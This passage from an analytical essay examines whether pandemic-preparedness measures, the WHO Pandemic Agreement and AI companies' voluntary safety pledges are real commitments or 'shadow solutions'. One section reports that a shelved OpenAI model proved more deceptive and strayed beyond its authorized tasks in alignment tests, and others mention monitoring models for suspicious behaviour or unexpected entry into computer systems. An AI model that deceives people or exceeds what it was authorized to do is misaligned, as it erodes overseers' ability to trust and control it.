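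Officials did act on some of the lessons. In 2018 the health service held Exercise Pica to follow up a lesson about expanding care during a pandemic, including by family doctors (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). Officials also drafted emergency legislation that they later used for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the Inquiry heard that by June 2020 the government had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons.

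The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much later. According to a City of Chicago presentation (2019), its main stage ran from 13 to 16 August 2019 and involved a strain of bird flu that spreads between people. In the scenario, 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (HHS, 2020) reported that there were too few sources of federal money for a severe pandemic and that existing plans did not set out how the government would be organized if the department took the lead.

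HuffPost repeats a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. But the department didn't finish its draft after-action report until October 2019, so officials had about two months before the new virus appeared. Britain had more than three years, so its unfinished list is much stronger evidence of neglect.

The American exercise also illustrates the Board's cycle, because panic over Ebola helped pay for a warning about the next disease. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, some of the money went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion.

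### The best-prepared countries on paper

In October 2019 two American organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information such as laws, plans and official reports. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability. Experts chose the weights used to combine each country's answers into a score out of 100.

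The average country scored 40.2 out of 100 on the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which measured preparedness for epidemics and pandemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the country was ready. By the end of the year both countries had reported more Covid-19 deaths per head than most others.

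Several early studies concluded that the Global Health Security Index had failed. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) found that scores did not match performance among rich countries. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to have a heavier burden of disease.

That perverse result may reflect the data more than preparedness. Covid-19 was far deadlier for the old, and rich countries tend to have older populations and better records of deaths. Suppose the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. Suppose also that an older country halves its infections, while a younger one lets the virus reach everybody.

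| Per 100,000 people | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---:|---:|
| People over 65 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Deaths if everyone caught the virus | 1,080 | 247 |
| Actual deaths | 540 | 247 |
| Recorded deaths, if the younger country records a third | 540 | 82 |
| Actual deaths divided by deaths if everyone caught it | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The older country did twice as well at protecting its people, but its recorded death rate is more than six times as high.

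*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) tried to correct for both problems. It used excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal, instead of recorded Covid-19 deaths. It divided this by the number expected from each country's age structure, much as in the last row of the table, and adjusted for differences in income. After these adjustments, countries with higher index scores tended to have lower mortality.

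This result is encouraging, but it appeared with one set of excess mortality estimates and not with those from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Many poor countries register few of their deaths, so every set depends partly on modelling. Several members of the team had also worked on the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a large study in *The Lancet*, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected, even after adjusting for age and other factors. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

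The studies also covered different periods and measured different outcomes. The earliest covered a few months in which the virus had reached some countries much earlier than others. *The Lancet* study examined infections and deaths among the infected separately, while Ledesma and colleagues measured total mortality, which reflects both. It is reasonable to reject the claim that preparation made things worse, but the evidence that a high score saved lives is only modest.

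The index's 2019 report said that no country was fully prepared, even those it ranked highest, and it placed the United States 175th for access to healthcare. A statement in April 2020 added that the American score did not mean the country was adequately prepared. This clarification came after the pandemic had begun, but the low average score and the poor American healthcare score had been public from the start. Anyone who quoted only the overall ranking was attending selectively to the one reassuring number. The index also recorded only whether a country had laboratories and plans, and could not show whether its leaders would use them well.

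### Complacency without hindsight

Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that many people in 2019 wrongly believed Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world. The government's main strategy dated from 2011, dealt with influenza, and focused more on coping with the effects of a pandemic than on stopping its spread. Responsibility for preparedness was divided confusingly among many bodies. Ministers did not hear a wide enough range of scientific views and did not challenge the advice they got. The report says groupthink often undermined that advice.

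Such findings are easy to reach in hindsight, so a fair test is whether each criticism rests on something people could have known in 2019. Some clearly pass. The 2011 strategy was visibly out of date, and the government's own exercise had shown that its plans were insufficient. The Inquiry also judged a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, since two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused outbreaks. In February 2016, British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, which called for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

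Other criticisms depend more on hindsight. Nobody in 2019 could have known how often people without symptoms would spread the new virus, or how long the public would accept a lockdown. Giving priority to influenza was defensible because it had caused the worst pandemic of the previous century, though it was harder to justify planning for almost nothing else.

The Inquiry's evidence shows more clearly that officials were complacent than why they were. In the models of group self-deception described earlier, people believe good news because they want to. Groupthink in the Inquiry's sense can also arise when well-meaning specialists read the same papers and nobody outside the group questions them. The assurance that Britain led the world was convenient for ministers, but Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the Inquiry that others had given it to him, so he may have believed it sincerely.

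The failure to act fully on the lessons from Cygnus is better evidence of motivated neglect, because officials knew about them. Part of the explanation is still innocent, since preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning. This put a danger with a known date ahead of one without, which is the kind of choice we would expect from people with short time horizons.

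Hallett's recommendations address the problem whatever its cause. They include a national exercise at least every three years, publication of its findings within three months, and outsiders whose job is to challenge official plans. Under the three-month rule, the government would have published the findings from Cygnus in early 2017. Britain held a large new exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

### A treaty full of qualifications

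Governments responded to the international failures with the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's annual assembly of member states adopted on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained, including Italy, Israel and Russia (IISD, *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, 2025).

The text published by WHO (2025) uses the word "shall" often, but usually qualifies it.

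| Subject | What each member must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and surveillance | Develop or strengthen national plans and programmes | "subject to the availability of resources" |
| Health systems | Take appropriate measures to keep them resilient | "within the means and resources at its disposal" |
| Technology for making vaccines and medicines | Promote its transfer, especially to developing countries | "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken |
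| Supplies bought during a pandemic | Consider setting some aside for countries in difficulty | The duty is only to consider it |
| Money | Strengthen predictable financing | "to the extent feasible" |

Some of these qualifications are reasonable, since a very poor country cannot build laboratories just because a treaty requires it to. But a rich government could halve its spending on disease surveillance and claim it lacked the resources, and no one could penalize it. The body that will oversee compliance must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", the same words governments used in the Paris Agreement, and can make only non-binding recommendations.

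A few duties are firmer. Each member must report on what it has done, and WHO will publish the reports, subject to confidentiality rules. Members must also have policies on adding conditions to publicly funded research contracts to promote fair access to the resulting products in an emergency. The agreement denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, which many people feared it would grant.

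### The missing annex

The agreement's most demanding part is a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. It is meant to work as follows:

1. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen quickly shares samples and its genetic sequence.
2. Laboratories and companies use them to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
3. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer gives WHO access to about 20% of its output as it is produced. At least 10% of output is a donation, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices.
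4. WHO distributes these supplies according to risk and need.

The value of this depends on which manufacturers participate. If the world made a billion doses of a vaccine a month and participating manufacturers made 60% of them, WHO would get 120 million doses a month, half of them free. If participating manufacturers made only 20%, WHO would get 40 million. The agreement leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer", and most other details, to an annex that governments had not yet written.

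Governments have since been unable to agree on a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) to a system that would oblige countries to share pathogens while letting companies choose whether to share benefits. Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) reports that most regional groups at the September talks wanted binding contracts with manufacturers. The European Union's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blamed the deadlock on ideology, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

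The developing countries take this position because once a genetic sequence is online, anyone can use it, and the country that shared it has nothing left to bargain with. African governments have therefore proposed that samples and data stay under national or regional control until a manufacturer signs a contract to share benefits. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes their objection to "access by design and benefit by convenience". However, waiting for permission could delay a company's work on a vaccine, and even a few weeks could matter in a fast pandemic.

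When WHO's assembly (2025) adopted the agreement, it asked for the annex by May 2026. On 1 May WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time. The assembly then gave them until its 2027 meeting, or an earlier special session, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In autumn 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that delegations saw signs of convergence and no reason to rush. On 13 November, after another round of talks, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirmed that member states were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027.

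No country has ratified the agreement, because none can sign it until the annex is ready. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. WHO's tobacco treaty, which needed only 40, came into force 21 months after it was adopted. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, about nine years after Covid-19 began.

The agreement also has no money of its own yet. It relies on a coordinating mechanism that is supposed to identify funding and help countries apply for it, but members cannot formally settle how this will work until the treaty is in force. The assembly increased WHO's funding in 2025, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes, but WHO was also losing its largest donor, the United States. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the United States had pulled out of the negotiations after President Trump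 decided to leave WHO. The withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The United States could still join the agreement, which is open to all countries. American companies might also sign contracts with WHO without their government, though the government could make this difficult.

### An advance, or the easy part

The best argument for the agreement is the promised share of production. During Covid-19, poor countries often waited while rich ones bought up the early vaccines. Developing countries made a fixed share, agreed in advance, one of their main demands, and the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes how negotiators accepted it. Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* counts the sharing system among the agreement's core contributions. WHO already had a similar arrangement for influenza, and by 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board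 estimated that it had secured more than 400 million vaccine doses for use in a pandemic.

The agreement could grow stronger too, though less easily than the ozone treaties. Members can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote, but it binds only countries that accept it. For technical annexes, members may choose a faster procedure that binds everyone who does not object within six months.

Critics answer that governments postponed the part that would require them to give something up. Apart from the annex, Third World Resurgence argues, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments. The Lowy Institute's article explains that some rich countries were protecting their companies, so the weak wording on technology partly reflects the interests of those who wrote it. The definition of a shadow solution requires this kind of evidence. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025*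 (2025) adds that nobody made it clear enough that countries could not yet sign the treaty, even as WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called its adoption historic. However, WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) did list the sharing talks among the next steps on the day of adoption.

The critics are right about what exists so far, but the rule that the agreement cannot be signed until the annex is agreed is evidence against calling the whole agreement a shadow solution. Governments that wanted only credit could have opened the easy articles for signature and left the annex for another decade. Because no country can ratify the promises without the sharing system, poorer countries have kept their bargaining power and used it to refuse terms they consider empty. The rule also delays the agreement's useful parts, such as public reporting, while the talks continue.

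Tedros has told negotiators that they need a system that works and "can be strengthened as we learn from experience", not a perfect one. This repeats the stepping-stone argument, which is most convincing if the first version already includes binding contracts, because companies will be much less willing to sign them once a pandemic has begun and every government is bidding for their vaccines. If a pandemic begins before the agreement is in force, the resolution only urges countries to follow the agreement's terms voluntarily.

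Even a complete agreement would do less about the pandemics that most threaten human survival. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of catastrophic risk concerns engineered pathogens, and the Board warned in 2019 that scientists could increasingly make or recreate dangerous microbes in laboratories. The agreement requires members' plans to cover laboratory safety and security, subject to available resources. But it contains little else about preventing someone from building such a pathogen, and its most detailed provisions deal with sharing vaccines after a disease has spread.

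## AI safety pledges by companies and governments

AI companies have made more specific promises about engineered pathogens than the Pandemic Agreement contains, because their models might help someone create one. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and protecting unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

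The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments were therefore a stopgap, which may have brought the regulations closer or taken their place.

### Promises before laws

The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. A company just behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model. Neither version explained how to check whether a company had complied.

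That same month, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document in which a company explains how it will measure and control catastrophic risks from its models. It consisted mainly of "if-then" promises. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

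At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, this demanded much more than the 2023 commitments, because keeping the promise might mean giving up a product. But each company chose its own level, much as each country writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement.

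### How well companies kept the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using their original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

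Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. Scores for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---:|---|
| Label or trace AI-made images and sound | 92% | Some companies passed because they make no such models; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
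| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments (one question) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed |
| Help citizens understand AI (one question) | 0% | Nobody passed |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this promise, but only the 17% in its abstract fits the individual scores. Of a possible three points each, eleven companies got none and three got two. Even if the other two companies got one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or about 17%.

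Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Protecting model weights is expensive and does little to attract customers. This is roughly what we would expect if companies mostly did what suited them anyway. But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. Companies also promised to report publicly in only one of the eight commitments.

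In other ways the scores may be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

The scores also don't measure depth, or how much a pledge changes what a company does, since OpenAI might have done most of the same things without promising to. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signers' business. The same problem affects estimates of Kyoto's effect. They suggest that companies report what they have done about a pledge, perhaps six months after making it, and whether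 they would have done it anyway.

More recent outside reviews have had greater access to a company's internal information but a narrower scope. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate is useful evidence about the danger, but not about whether Anthropic keeps its promises. To check that, Anthropic's framework provides for a yearly outside review of its main procedures, but it requires outside review of its risk assessments only in narrow circumstances.

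AI will probably do more of this checking. Anthropic plans to use it to search development records for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. *The perfect technological storm* (Kaas, 2024) echoes Gardiner's title, but is about moral complacency when people delegate judgement to machines, rather than extinction or duties to later generations. Kaas argues that machines calculate very well but lack the ethical commitment that real judgement requires. People may still hand decisions to them and stop feeling responsible, because the machines' workings are opaque, people trust automated results too readily, and it is hard to say who should answer for a mistake. A company could therefore keep every promise to monitor its models without anyone thinking hard about what the monitoring found.

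### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version of the framework removed that language, and Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day. Together with those Williams and Freund report, they run roughly as follows:

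1. Tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models are available.
2. Ambiguous results make a weak case for action by other companies or by governments, and the American government has moved slowly.
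3. One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable states.
4. If a careful company pauses and others don't, less careful ones may take the lead.
5. So Anthropic should promise what it can do alone and recommend the rest to the whole industry.

The first reason is another instance of the evidence dilemma, which Anthropic had tried to avoid by setting its thresholds in advance. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to notice when a model crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

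Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic weakened its promises about the future without weakening any safeguard already in place. Its promise of security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry. The old policy required a detailed safety case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and crossing it doesn't require that safety case. In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

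The pause commitment had never been absolute. From its second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. The change was therefore smaller than it looked, because the earlier promise was weaker than it had seemed. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Letting the public believe that a policy does more than it does is one of the conditions for a shadow solution.

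The fourth reason matters most, and its strength depends on how much riskier the rival is and how likely a pause is to prompt regulation. For example, suppose a careful developer would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and its nearest rival a 10% risk. If the careful developer pauses and the rival takes over, the risk rises from 5% to 10%. But a pause might also alarm governments into imposing rules that cut the risk to 1%. Pausing is then better only if the chance of such rules is above about 56%. If the rival's risk were 6% instead of 10%, the chance would only need to be above 20%.

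The case against pausing alone is strong for a company that is much safer than its rivals, but rather weak for one that is only a little safer. A company is badly placed to judge how much safer it is. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one and use that belief to justify continuing. Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its rivals may still be true, but because the belief is convenient, someone outside the company should check it.

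Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than making a promise that won't be kept. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less without publishing more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, complaining that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and had already altered some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. So many versions don't necessarily mean the policy was getting weaker, but few outsiders can keep track of commitments that change this often.

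Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would betray the purpose of the policy. John Dashwood, in *Sense and Sensibility*, reinterpreted his promise until it was easy to keep, then announced that he would strictly fulfil it. Anthropic did better by admitting that it was promising less. Still, it withdrew its original promise before that promise had required it to pause, which shows how little a voluntary commitment can bind the company that wrote it.

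### The critics' statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It also criticizes Anthropic for racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, while warning against it. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

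The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon with the movement to accelerate AI. People who disagree this much about the danger can agree that a company is insincere, but they are unlikely to agree on what it should do instead.

It is unfair to say that Anthropic made the February change "quietly", since it announced and defended the change at length. The word better fits some of the details, such as the removal of references to cyberattacks, which Anthropic doesn't explain in the new policy. The charge about racing is more serious. Anthropic again answers that less careful developers would otherwise get there first, so anyone who rejects that reasoning about the pause should reject it here too.

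Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from present systems, such as fraud and ordinary chatbot errors. In her view, the February change merely dropped a "veneer of safety". Her complaint is the reverse of Gardiner's, because she thinks talk about the future distracts from people who are already being harmed. A company could have both faults if it talked about future people but spent little on protecting anyone.

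### Two expensive delays

OpenAI has also had to choose between its standards and its schedule. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes how the company abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

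On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

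These decisions are evidence that companies sometimes hold back when it matters, but they are imperfect tests. Customers don't want to pay for an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the theft of a model's weights would be a commercial disaster as well as a public danger. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice. A harder test would be a danger that falls on outsiders and that customers would never notice.

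Anthropic also stopped promising to hold back but still held back nine months later, so the presence or absence of a pledge may be a poor guide to whether a company will show restraint. The same announcement shows that Anthropic recommends more restraint than it will exercise alone. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

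### Governments after Bletchley

Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared there that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit six months later, AI companies promised not to build models they couldn't make safe. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration.

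The Bletchley summit was called the "AI Safety Summit", the Paris one the "AI Action Summit", and the next, in New Delhi in 2026, the "AI Impact Summit". The change of name doesn't prove that governments cared less about safety, and poorer countries had good reason to want to discuss who benefits from AI. But the companies that had made promises at the Seoul summit had little reason to fear that governments would hold them to account at the later ones.

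In the United States a new set of voluntary promises has followed the first. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Semafor, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes, describes it as nonbinding. According to a Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to these dates:

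| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for its internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

The promise to hire an auditor is easier to check than the 2023 promise to empower safety teams, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has hired one. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and none of the milestones Reuters lists requires the auditor to publish its findings. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if its auditor was timid and its standards were low.

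The government's ability to check is also in doubt. Its AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is supposed to be independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that has praised a company for cooperating, or is in a dispute with it, may not want a neutral test result.

Governments can act forcefully when they want to. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, days after its release. The government lifted the restrictions within about a month. In August, the White House decided not to publish its framework for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. An unpublished framework may restrain companies, but the public can't tell whether it protects anyone, and the next administration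 can drop it without explanation.

Talks between the United States and China are at an even earlier stage. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reports that after a September summit the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

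An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. The agreement on military decisions may be sincere, but it is too vague to break. If an AI system picks a hundred targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, both governments could say that a human was involved.

### Did the pledges lead to laws or delay them?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now impose legal duties on developers of the most powerful models. These laws differ from the pledges, and from each other, in who sets the standard and what happens to a company that does not meet it.

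| Measure | Who sets the standard | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies, in general terms | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | None |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Each company, on topics that the law lists | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The law, with details in a code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
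| White House Accord, 2026 | Mostly each company, by agreed dates | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistle-blowers. It goes further than the Paris Agreement by requiring developers to keep their own promises. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write modest ones. Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious goals in documents it calls nonbinding. The fines are also small for such companies. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion. The European maximum is much higher, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

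The best case for the pledges is that they served as drafts of these laws. Companies showed that they could write a safety framework, test models against it and still do business. To meet its own standard, Anthropic developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and began using them in May 2025. Legislators could then require every company to do what several already did, and no company could plausibly call it impossible. Anthropic claims that its policy helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code. Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks provided a foundation for these rules. Mowshowitz agrees about the two American laws, and his agreement is better evidence because he is otherwise so critical.

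The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first pledges, so the pledges could at most have shaped its details. The Act also binds companies that make no pledges. Meta, for example, refused to sign the code of practice in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

Critics of "ethics washing" think companies make a show of ethics to prevent regulation. Their best evidence comes from the United States, where companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 that were meant to last until regulation arrived. More than three years later, states have led on regulation, Amodei is still proposing what a federal law should contain, and the White House has responded to the latest alarms with another voluntary agreement. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. This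 could matter politically, since experiments have found that companies' voluntary programmes make voters and officials less keen on strict laws.

This argument lacks evidence that Congress would have acted without the pledges. The American government changed hands in 2025, the new administration wanted to beat China, and some companies directly lobbied against laws. Any of these could explain the delay on its own.

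In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning among other things that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that mainly requires what the leading companies had already promised to do. The pledges therefore don't seem to have prevented a law in California. They may have made one easier to pass, while also giving legislators a modest set of requirements to settle for.

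A weak federal law might do more than any pledge to block a strong one, because it can override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in October 2026 that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote a month later that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. In June he had argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as it does unsafe aircraft. People who see voluntary promises as stepping stones to stronger rules would hope for this from a company that began with such promises, but it is unclear whether Anthropic will use its political influence to support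 the stronger version of a federal law.

### If the danger is overstated

Weak measures may be enough if the danger is small. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society slowly, the average score of 53% is not alarming, and pledges are better than laws because companies can revise them as they learn.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, goes further, charging that Amodei uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out smaller companies and open models (Fortune, 2026). If Sacks is right, a strict law could itself be a shadow solution, presented as protection for humanity but written to benefit one firm. The risk is real, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford expensive audits more easily than a start-up can. But lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers, as SB 53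 largely does, and even if a company wants a rule for selfish reasons, the rule may still be good.

Doubt about extinction also excuses some of the weak measures better than others. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control may reasonably see no need for a promise to pause, but should still want companies to secure their model weights and reward people who report flaws, since thieves and fraudsters can do a great deal of damage with ordinary AI. Companies' scores on these two promises were among their lowest.

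A developer that thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated can consistently offer modest safeguards, but one that tells governments its technology could kill vast numbers of people can't then call its safeguards adequate on the grounds that the danger is small. It has to argue instead that it is doing all it can while others race, which raises the question of how much safer it really is than its competitors.

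## How to tell a shadow solution from a real commitment

If both inaction and modest action count as evidence that a policy is a shadow solution, it is hard to see what could count against the charge. For example, a determined critic could read both of Anthropic's big decisions of 2026 as signs of insincerity, arguing that dropping the promise to pause shows the company never meant it, and that delaying a model by six weeks was an easy way to look careful.

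Gardiner answers that his analysis of climate politics was a "bold hypothesis that could have been falsified by events". When Gardiner first published it, DeSombre expected Kyoto to grow stronger, as the ozone treaties had, and others still had confidence in Paris in 2016. Governments could have proved him wrong by agreeing to deep emissions cuts with real penalties, but they didn't, and he takes the past quarter of a century as evidence for his analysis.

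This reply is fair, since inaction and modest action can both support a theory if strong action would count against it. But the record supports him less than he suggests, because mistrust between well-meaning governments, as in the stag hunt, could have produced the same record.

Gardiner also thinks that even if countries reach net zero in 2050, meaning that they remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit, it will probably be for reasons other than the Paris Agreement. He may be right, but on this view falling emissions alone could never show that the agreement was a real commitment. Judging it fairly requires examining what the signers did and why.

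The definition of a shadow solution suggests several observations that would count heavily against the charge in a particular case:

- The people who chose the policy accept a net loss within their own lifetimes or terms of office, for the sake of benefits that come later.
- When two measures would cost them the same, they choose the one that does more for later people.
- The weakest clauses hurt the people who wrote them, so self-interest cannot explain the weakness.
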